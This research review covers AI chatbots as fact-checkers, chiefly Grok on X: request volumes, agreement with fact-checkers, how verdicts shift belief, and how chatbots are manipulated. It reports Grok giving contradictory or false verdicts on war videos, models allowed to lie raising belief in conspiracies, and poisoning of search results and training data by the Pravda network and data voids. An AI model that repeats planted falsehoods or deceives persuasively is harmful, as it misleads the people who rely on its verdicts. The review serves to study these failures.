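Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

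That is roughly 7,000 requests a day. Use has probably grown since. Wack and Warren's 10% sample from early 2026 implies about 8,000 requests a day for Grok alone, even though they searched for only four phrases, such as "is this true". *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) puts the number of users asking Grok for a fact-check at tens of thousands a day.

Bobek and colleagues give a broader picture of what people want from Grok. They collected 169,137 prompts with Grok's replies, dating from March to May 2025 and in many languages, and had Google's Gemma 3 model sort them by purpose:

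| Purpose | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Asking for information | 36.6% |
| Checking whether something is true | 17.8% |
| Debate | 12.5% |
| Humour | 9.9% |
| Explaining or translating a post | 4.4% |

The remaining prompts included small talk and requests for images. The 17.8% for checking is more than twice the 7.6% that Renault and colleagues report, but they counted only requests in English. About half of Bobek and colleagues' prompts were in English. If the 7.6% is a share of interactions in all languages, and about half of those were also in English, then requests for checking made up about 15% of the English interactions, which is fairly close to 17.8%.

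Bobek and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because 76.8% of users in their sample prompted Grok only once. This is weak evidence, since they sampled replies at random and did not follow particular users. Their sample contains 169,137 replies from nearly three months, which is only a small share of the total, since Grok posted about 450,000 times in four days in June 2025. Someone who asked Grok ten questions could easily appear in the sample only once.

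Some people ask Grok "is this true?" only to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify the requests, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous, so estimates of how many requests are sincere depend a lot on the method.

### Half of the doubted posts were true, according to Grok

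Fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts on claims they find to be false, while Grok answers whatever users ask and its verdicts are split much more evenly between true and false. Of the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on the rest.

Grok's verdicts alone can't establish how many of the posts were true. As a check, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the cases to Perplexity's Sonar model with web search. When Sonar reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same mistake, as the tests of voting showed, but the posts do seem to be split roughly evenly between true and false.

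In the accuracy tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected about a third of PolitiFact's true claims, but this hardly affected its overall accuracy because so few of the claims were true. If half the posts people asked about on X were true, a bot with the same error rate on true claims would wrongly cast doubt on about one in six of all those posts.

Community Notes can't correct that kind of error, because X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in Wack and Warren's sample as not misleading, and none of them could be displayed.

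### Who asks, and whose posts they question

Renault and colleagues found that users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts as inaccurate than Democrats'.

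The second result is consistent with earlier work using professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people. It is also hard to attribute to the politics of the people asking, because Grok and Perplexity have such different users. But the result depends on which posts users picked, just as fact-checkers' results depend on which claims they choose, so it can't show how accurate each party's posts are overall.

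The posts people pick for checking also depend on the tool. X lets users request a Community Note on a post. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that these requests are more often for posts by Democrats, while note writers more often choose posts by Republicans.

### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts and compared their ratings with the bots' public replies. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly less than the 64.0% agreement between fact-checkers. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, at rates not significantly different from 64.0%.

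Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both bots had rated. On 13.6% of the posts, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar agreed about as often in the Lenz study, although the claims and models were different.

The 54.5% measures how often Grok agrees with fact-checkers, who also make mistakes, so its accuracy may differ. Suppose each fact-checker picks the right label 80% of the time, and two fact-checkers never make the same mistake about a post. They would then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of posts, which is the figure in the study. A perfect bot would agree with each of them 80% of the time. On the same assumptions, a bot that agrees with them 54.5% of the time is right about 68% of the time (0.545 / 0.8).

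These assumptions are too simple, since some posts have no single right label and people do make the same mistakes. But the example shows that if Grok agreed with the fact-checkers as often as they agree with each other, it would be about as good as one fact-checker working without an editor. A gap of nearly 10 points in agreement could also mean a somewhat larger gap in accuracy.

The gap is uncertain because 100 posts is a small sample. Renault and four co-authors revised the paper in September 2026 under the title *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren, the new version counts 1,555,275 requests, and three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts for it. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, 1.4 points below the 59.3% rate at which fact-checkers agreed with each other. Wack and Warren give this figure for Grok-3, the underlying model, so it may describe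 answers obtained through developer access and not the replies that users saw on X.

Grok's better results through developer access could be because the researchers used a newer version, or because the public bot had instructions to keep its replies short. Timing could also matter. The bot on X has to answer when the user asks, while a researcher who asks the same question weeks later may give the model a chance to find articles published in the meantime. Full Fact's trial also used developer access, so these results give no reason to think the trial made Grok look worse than the version on X.

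Another comparison, by Glauser, uses displayed Community Notes as the reference. Grok and Perplexity mostly agreed with the notes that a post was misleading, but rated 21% to 28% of such posts true. In some of these cases, the models were probably not wrong about the main claim. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37% of the notes concerned framing, missing context, outdated information or minor details and did not dispute the main claim.

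All these comparisons use verdicts from 2025 or early 2026. Grok 4 did very well on Suzgun and colleagues' news questions in February 2026, so the current bot may well be better than the one Renault and colleagues studied. But ordinary news questions are easier than disputed posts, and no published comparison with fact-checkers covers Grok's public replies from late 2026.

### What happened when people knew the verdict came from Grok

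Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether fact-checks by these bots change what people believe. People who saw the fact-checks judged claims more accurately, and the improvement was about as large as in studies of professional fact-checks.

Republican and Democratic participants responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. This is probably because Americans associate Grok with Musk, whose politics are well known, while many have no opinion of Perplexity.

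Users on X always see Grok's name, so the version of the experiment that revealed it is closer to real use. But unlike people who tag Grok on X, the participants did not choose to ask for a fact-check. Someone who tags Grok to win an argument may be less willing to accept an unwelcome verdict than a survey participant with no stake in it.

### One video, 312 answers

In June 2025 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, studied Grok's answers during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts by Grok from 12 to 15 June and used GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with verification, such as whether a video was fake.

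The most informative part of DFRLab's study is a single case, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that got more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it answered 312 times. The study gives no overall error rate because DFRLab did not grade all 130,000 posts.

Grok's answers about the airport video varied widely. Sometimes, within the same minute, it denied that the airport had been destroyed and confirmed that strikes had damaged it. In some replies, it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. In others, it claimed that the video showed the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

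Before X displayed a Community Note on the post, 31% of Grok's answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but named a different airport. At those rates, if two people asked before the note appeared, there was about a 45% chance that Grok would tell only one of them the damage was real.

The case comes close to testing whether Grok answers the same question consistently, although users worded their questions differently and new reports kept appearing. Changes in the news can't easily explain contradictory answers given within the same minute, so random variation and wording probably caused much of the inconsistency.

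Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note appearing, and used it 67 times to explain that the video was not authentic. It still called the video real in some later answers. In another case, genuine reports from CBS News, CNN and *Newsweek* misled Grok into accepting an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv. Grok cited the reports to support its verdict, but they showed only that there had been strikes.

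Grok was more consistent about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. It said in more than 170 answers that it could not verify this. A written claim about a well-known person may be easier for Grok than a video.

Grok had similar problems in the next war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content was far more common and spread much further than in earlier conflicts. By 11 March, Mantzarlis had written that Grok confidently spread misinformation about the American strikes, as it had about the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia. X's head of product had also publicly corrected Grok.

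Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict about fast-moving news, but he thinks users' questions are useful. He runs a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most fact-check requests, which can show journalists what people are wondering about. Because Grok judged about half of the questioned posts to be true, many "is this true?" replies are a sign that a post needs checking but don't show that it is false.

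### Did Grok reduce the number of Community Notes?

Renault and colleagues noticed that users submitted substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok's launch in March 2025. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou measured the decline, according to a January 2026 report by Indicator, a news site about digital deception. Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before the launch to estimate what would have happened without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell significantly below that estimate.

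Grok is a plausible cause. Asking it takes a few seconds and almost always produces an answer, while writing a note takes work and about 90% of notes never appear on a post. The fall in requests is the easiest part to explain, because a person who would have requested a note can now ask Grok and get an answer before anyone has written a note.

But the launch may not have caused the fall in note-writing. Zhou and Hou's method cannot separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed in March 2025, and their result depends on a trend from only three months. Donald Trump returned to the presidency during those months, when political argument on X may have been unusually intense. If so, note-writing would probably have declined in the spring anyway. Renault and colleagues say their own data provide no evidence of a causal effect, though they suspect that users treat Grok as a substitute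 for notes.

Community Notes also had problems before Grok arrived. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the share of notes that raters found helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) found that new contributors were giving up sooner. A year after writing their first note, 40% of those who started in the second half of 2023 were still contributing, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

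This earlier decline does not rule out Grok as a cause, although it is sometimes taken to. The share of notes rated helpful can fall while people write just as many, and the number of monthly authors had been steady at around 40,000 since the second half of 2024. Enthusiasm could already have been fading, and Grok could still have caused a sudden drop. The one-year figure for people who joined in late 2024 also covers months when Grok was already available.

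Bobek and colleagues compared individual posts that users had asked Grok about. After accounting for factors such as the number of replies, they found that posts with more Grok prompts were neither significantly more nor significantly less likely to get a request for a note or to have a note displayed. They conclude that Grok and Community Notes work largely in parallel, but say they can't tell from their data whether Grok affects notes. Their comparison could also easily miss the kind of substitution that Zhou and Hou describe. If a contributor gets used to asking Grok and stops writing notes altogether, fewer notes are available for all posts on X, including those that nobody asks Grok about.

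The total number of new notes has not collapsed. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues counted 2,750,917 notes up to 1 June 2026, and Wack and Warren counted 3,133,544 in the release of 1 October. If the two counts cover the same kinds of notes, about 96,000 notes were added each month between them, compared with an average of about 64,000 a month from January 2024 to May 2026. But AI programs have been writing some of the notes since September 2025, so the total could rise while people write fewer.

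Grok probably drew some people away from requesting notes, but it is unclear from this evidence how much it reduced note-writing. A better test would compare periods when most users could use Grok with periods when they couldn't. This might be possible because X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, but researchers would have to adjust for the larger number of posts worth correcting at busy times.

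## Do AI verdicts make people's beliefs more accurate?

AI verdicts mostly make people's beliefs about a claim more accurate when the verdicts are right and less accurate when the verdicts are wrong. In a July 2026 study of chatbots with web search, most verdicts were right, and people came to trust true headlines more and false ones less. An earlier experiment, using a 2023 version of ChatGPT that confirmed only 3 of 20 true headlines, found no overall benefit. Two studies retested people later and found that they had become no better at judging news on their own.

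### Headline discernment

Researchers often measure the effect of fact-checks by headline discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false ones. If people believe 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, their discernment is 30 percentage points. A tool that lowered belief in true and false headlines by the same number of percentage points would leave discernment unchanged.

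A model that is usually right can still lower discernment. Suppose it correctly rejects 90% of false headlines but also rejects 20% of true ones. If readers already doubted the false headlines, a correct rejection might lower belief by only 2 points, while a wrong one lowers it by 20. If the model's other verdicts change nothing, average belief falls by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points for false headlines and 0.2 × 20 = 4 points for true ones. Discernment drops by 2.2 points, although the model judged 85% of the headlines correctly.

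Unsure answers can do harm too. A reader who expects a fact-checker to reject falsehoods may take "I can't confirm this" as a sign that the headline could well be true.

### ChatGPT and 40 headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (PNAS, 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within each half, one group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, a third could click a button to reveal them, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by a person. The study used ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search.

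ChatGPT rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. It confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, rejected four and was unsure about 13. The true headlines were more recent, so its training text probably covered fewer of them.

People who saw all of ChatGPT's answers had 4.5 points less discernment than those who saw none, though this could be due to chance. The effects of particular verdicts were clearer. Belief fell by 13 points for true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly rejected and rose by 9 points for false headlines it was unsure about. These two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT correctly rejected did not change significantly.

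People were 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, but also 10 points more willing to share false ones when its verdict was uncertain.

The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. Comparing them with the AI fact-checks is unfair, because every human fact-check had a clear, correct verdict, and readers also learned whether the publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues also added the group that saw human fact-checks a year later, at the request of reviewers. Still, the result shows that much of a fact-check's value can come from confirming what is true, which is where models have often done worst.

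DeVerna said in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that the version of ChatGPT was outdated and that other models or more interactive settings might give different results. The 2026 study below used a newer model and a live conversation.

### Convincing but wrong explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that others had written to be hard to check. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, which had read ten passages from Wikipedia about each claim and gave the right verdict 78% of the time. This table shows how often people were right:

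| What people saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | – | 73% | 56% |

The last two columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right, using the same split for every group. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages did not significantly reduce this harm. Showing arguments for both sides did, but it also removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right.

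Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable than reading the model's explanations, although it took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. Which method is better depends on how accurate the model is. Compared with people who read the passages, people who read explanations were 8 points more accurate when the explanation was right and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong, so explanations help more if they are right more than about 70% of the time. In the study they were right 78% of the time, and the two methods were nearly equal. If people reacted in the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 82% of claims correctly with explanations and 77% with passages. They would still do better with passages on the 10% of claims the model got wrong, which matters if a mistake could be dangerous. All of these figures are rough because each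 group had only 16 people.

### Chatbots that lean left or right

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested whether people accept verdicts from a chatbot whose politics differ from their own. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot on GPT-5.1 with web search. They instructed each one to reflect its side's views and let it search only news sites with the same leaning. Both chatbots had to begin their answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and, where possible, cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes.

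In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then discussed four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. In the second, 293 people each chose one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines. He and colleagues listed examples of each chatbot's sources, such as MSNBC or Breitbart, but didn't describe the chatbots as liberal or conservative.

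The chatbots labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines correctly. For true headlines, the left-leaning chatbot was right 88% to 91% of the time and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. The average changes in trust were:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
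| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline reduced the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as a right one improved it. Wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines more easily than they raised trust in false ones. An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust, unlike ChatGPT's unsure answers in the PNAS study. People may be more likely to take a formal label as a warning than a paragraph saying that something is possible.

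The overall effect was clearly positive because most verdicts were right. Suppose the chatbots labelled 86% of true headlines and 90% of false ones correctly and gave the rest the opposite label. If each label changed trust as much as it did in the first experiment, average trust would rise by about 0.7 points for true headlines and fall by about the same amount for false ones.

How distant people thought the chatbot's politics were from their own mattered very little. It did not affect how far their trust in false headlines fell. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines that were unwelcome to the participant's side rose slightly less if the chatbot seemed politically remote than if it seemed only moderately distant. Party made more of a difference in the earlier experiment when people knew that a verdict came from Grok, perhaps because Grok has a famous owner and these chatbots did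 not.

When they had the choice, people still preferred a chatbot that shared their politics. Among liberals, 89% picked the left-leaning one, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This did little harm here because both chatbots usually reached the correct verdict. The study therefore shows that people can accept a correct verdict from a politically slanted chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots whose slant makes them get the facts wrong.

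### Why the results differ

He and his colleagues suggest three reasons their chatbots helped and ChatGPT did not in the PNAS study. Their chatbots could search the web, their headlines were all recent, and people could ask follow-up questions instead of reading a fixed answer.

Accuracy on true headlines probably explains much of the difference between the studies, since it was 15% in the PNAS study and at least 80% here. But it can't explain why correct rejections lowered trust in 2026 and had no significant effect on belief in 2023. Part of the reason may be that a five-point scale can register a small loss of trust that a yes-or-no question misses. He and colleagues also compared the same person's ratings before and after a conversation, and some people may have changed their rating because they thought the study expected it. This could make the changes look larger, but it can't fully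 explain the benefit.

A study with a control group found a much smaller benefit. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. Some received links to sources, some received a written explanation, and others talked with a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 70B, which asked about the picture and its source before giving a verdict. The chatbot improved discernment by about a tenth of a standard deviation compared with no help, while links and written explanations had no significant effect. All three made people slightly less willing to share the false captions.

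These gains are small, but the conversation was also unusual because it made people work through five steps. When someone asks a chatbot "is this true?", it normally gives the answer first.

### Does the improvement last?

A fact-check can change what someone believes about one claim, but there is little good evidence that it also teaches them to judge later ones.

When Jaidka and colleagues retested people a week later without the chatbot, its advantage had gone. They argue that the people who had used it got worse relative to the control group. The evidence for this decline is weak, because it was not statistically significant across the three countries (p = 0.09) and the clearer results came from particular countries and analyses. The effects of ordinary fact-checks can also fade: Jaidka and colleagues cite one study in which the effects lasted at least two weeks and another in which they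 disappeared within weeks.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news pictures and headlines were real, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy was 21 points higher on average after the discussion than before it. When they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15 points lower in the last session than in the first, mainly because they missed more fakes.

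Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may erode people's ability to detect misinformation. But no group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain the decline. People showed no significant decline at the start of each session, before they used the AI. If they had lost the skill, we would expect a decline then too. The 21-point gain is also a best case, because the researchers had in advance removed every item that their system misjudged.

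When a conversation changes what people believe about its topic, the change may last longer. Rani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chatbot substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories by answering each person's arguments with facts.

### Do people check the sources or notice errors?

Most people don't check the sources a chatbot cites. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT in March 2024 and showed the answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants checked citations for only about 10% of the answers that had them, although 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. Hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, so some checks may not have involved reading the source.

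People trusted answers more when they had citations, even when Ding and colleagues had replaced the real links with random ones from other people's questions. Random links increased trust less than relevant ones did. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or they may have become suspicious when they saw that the link had nothing to do with the answer.

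Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, similarly found in an experiment with 4,927 Americans that links made people trust Google's AI summaries more, and that broken or invented links raised trust as much as real ones. A fact-checking chatbot's wrong verdict may therefore be more persuasive with a list of sources than without one, even if none of the sources supports it.

People sometimes notice errors in a model's reasoning. In the study by Si and colleagues, participants who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts showing it was true. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, so people may find the remaining errors harder to spot.

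People also often ignore good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of decisions made with AI advice, on subjects from skin cancer to news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They were somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but mostly they stuck to their first judgement. In Rani and colleagues' study, by contrast, people changed a wrong answer in 81% of conversations, so evidence and discussion may persuade people more than a recommendation alone.

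Language models can be persuasive without being truthful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told several leading models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and allowed the models to lie. The models could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also reported more trust in AI afterwards than those who heard the case against it. Later corrections reversed the rise in belief, but people who trust AI more after being misled have less reason to look for a correction.

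### Does an AI label make a verdict more believable?

There is little sign that people believe a statement more because an AI wrote it. Li and Aral showed people identical search answers and told some of them that AI had produced the text. On average, those people trusted it less and were less willing to share it. The drop in trust is less certain, because it was the only main result whose statistical significance changed in a further check. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a 2026 experiment with nutrition texts, found that people often overlooked the source, and that it rarely affected their judgement even when they noticed it.

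People who distrust news organisations may respond differently. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, warnings attributed to AI worked better for this group than warnings from other sources. That would be useful, because a newspaper's fact-check may not convince them.

### Public trust in AI fact-checking

Few surveys ask directly about AI fact-checking. Glauser reported in the medical journal JMIR in April 2026 that much less is known about public views of AI fact-checkers than of human ones. In the survey she describes, both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to individual laypeople, but they could trust a panel of laypeople as much as experts, or more, if it was large and politically balanced and its members had consulted each other. The survey is sometimes relevant to Community Notes, but it includes no figure for trust in AI.

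The closest measure comes from *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026), which asked participants in two experiments whether AI was good for society, useful for fact-checking and trustworthy. The average across the three questions was slightly favourable, at 4.5 in one experiment and 4.6 in the other on a scale from 1 to 7. The score for the fact-checking question alone could have been much higher or lower.

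In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 44% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to provide reliable health information.

How much people say they trust AI in general may not reliably predict how they use its answers. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted AI answers more spent less time on them. But people who say they distrust AI may still accept a verdict that comes with a clear explanation.

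### What changes when people choose to ask

Most of these experiments required participants to read a verdict, whereas chatbot users choose what to ask about, which may affect the results. In the PNAS study, among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened few. People who opened an answer that correctly called a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the answer closed.

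Reading the answer did not necessarily make them believe the headlines. People may have clicked on headlines they already found convincing and then ignored verdicts they disliked. People who click often may also believe more headlines in general. Either way, an experiment that assigns verdicts at random could overestimate how much verdicts help people who ask mainly to confirm what they think, and underestimate how much they help people who are undecided.

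The effect of AI verdicts also depends on the share of claims that are false. Experiments usually show as many false headlines as true ones, which is close to the mix of posts that people ask Grok about, judging by its own verdicts. If a platform attached an AI verdict to every headline, a much larger share of the headlines would be true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 headlines were false, and a model rejected 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It would reject 45 false headlines and about 48 true ones, so just over half of its warnings would be wrong. Discernment could still improve, because the model would also confirm about 900 true headlines.

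A more realistic experiment would give a random half of participants a fact-checking chatbot for a month and let them decide when to use it. Researchers could then test both groups on that month's news, including claims that people had asked the chatbot about and claims they had not.

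## How can AI verdicts be manipulated to spread falsehoods?

People can get an AI verdict that supports a falsehood by publishing false pages for models to find, asking a question that assumes the falsehood, changing a chatbot's instructions, or asking several models and quoting only the one that agrees. Tests show that false pages and loaded questions can produce false answers, and xAI has admitted that someone changed Grok's instructions to steer its answers on a political topic. Selective quoting would be easy, but no one seems to have measured it. Still, in a test that NPR published in August 2026, chatbots debunked falsehoods that governments spread about three-quarters of the time.

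### The Pravda network

A chatbot may find a false page through web search while it is answering, or the page may already be in the model's training text. The first problem is easier to fix because a company can block a site once someone identifies it, whereas removing something a model has learned may require retraining the model.

The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard counted about 150 of them and found that they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filter out the network's pages, puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, and the technology site The Decoder reported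 that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was probably targeting language models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". A month later, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

The sites' low readership suggests, but doesn't prove, that they exist to feed chatbots. Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a contractor paid by volume would also have a reason to publish millions of articles that few people read.

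### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, propose data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a subject that few reliable pages cover, so a search returns mostly unreliable ones. A chatbot that finds nothing better may repeat their claims, even if nobody wrote the pages to influence chatbots.

The two explanations predict different things. If grooming works, Pravda sites should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions about Kremlin claims. If data voids are the problem, they should turn up mainly when the claim is obscure. To test this, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers:

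| Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's audit, on very specific claims | 160 | 14 |
| 5 on obscure claims from Pravda articles | 160 | 20 |

Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and only four of these cited a Pravda link as support. Most of the other answers with such a link warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, though about a third treated Pravda as one side in conflicting reports.

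This is fairly good evidence that the sites turn up mainly in data voids, but the test was small, and nearly all the links came from Copilot. The test also provides little evidence about whether models pick up the sites' falsehoods in training, because a model can repeat a falsehood it has learned without linking to anything.

The test also cannot settle whether the Pravda network is trying to influence chatbots, because a network that filled data voids on purpose would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that such a network would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But publishing that broadly will fill data voids too. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) mentions the group's earlier research showing that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting data voids.

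The evidence of intent is better for another Russian operation. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA, the documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with news sites, fake think tanks and imitations of Wikipedia. One project for Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents show that the agency wanted to influence chatbots, but not that it succeeded. They also don't show who runs Pravda or why.

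False pages can be very effective when a question falls into a data void. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, on claims that Russian state-aligned sites had promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning, but the published rates imply that Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. These rates are much higher than the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, probably largely because GDI asked only about data voids.

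Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI kept 191 such sites out of Claude's search results, they almost disappeared from its sources, but about as many answers agreed with the claims (10 and 13 out of 34). That sample is too small to rule out a benefit. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda because such pages also appeared on mainstream sites.

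Taken together, this evidence suggests that some Russian organisations do try to influence chatbots, and that they succeed mainly where reliable pages are scarce.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Huo describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which also return propaganda. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025, along with its own fact-checks. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

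In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and also the AI summaries that the first three often show above their links. It then asked three things about each AI answer:

- Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
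- Did it reach the right conclusion?

NPR counted three yeses as a debunk, three noes as a complete failure and any mix as "muddled". A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average, and complete failures were less common among them than among the search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots and Google's AI summary corrected the premise.

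The AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, but less often than the chatbots did, and they failed completely more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the falsehood, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing showed one for fewer than half.

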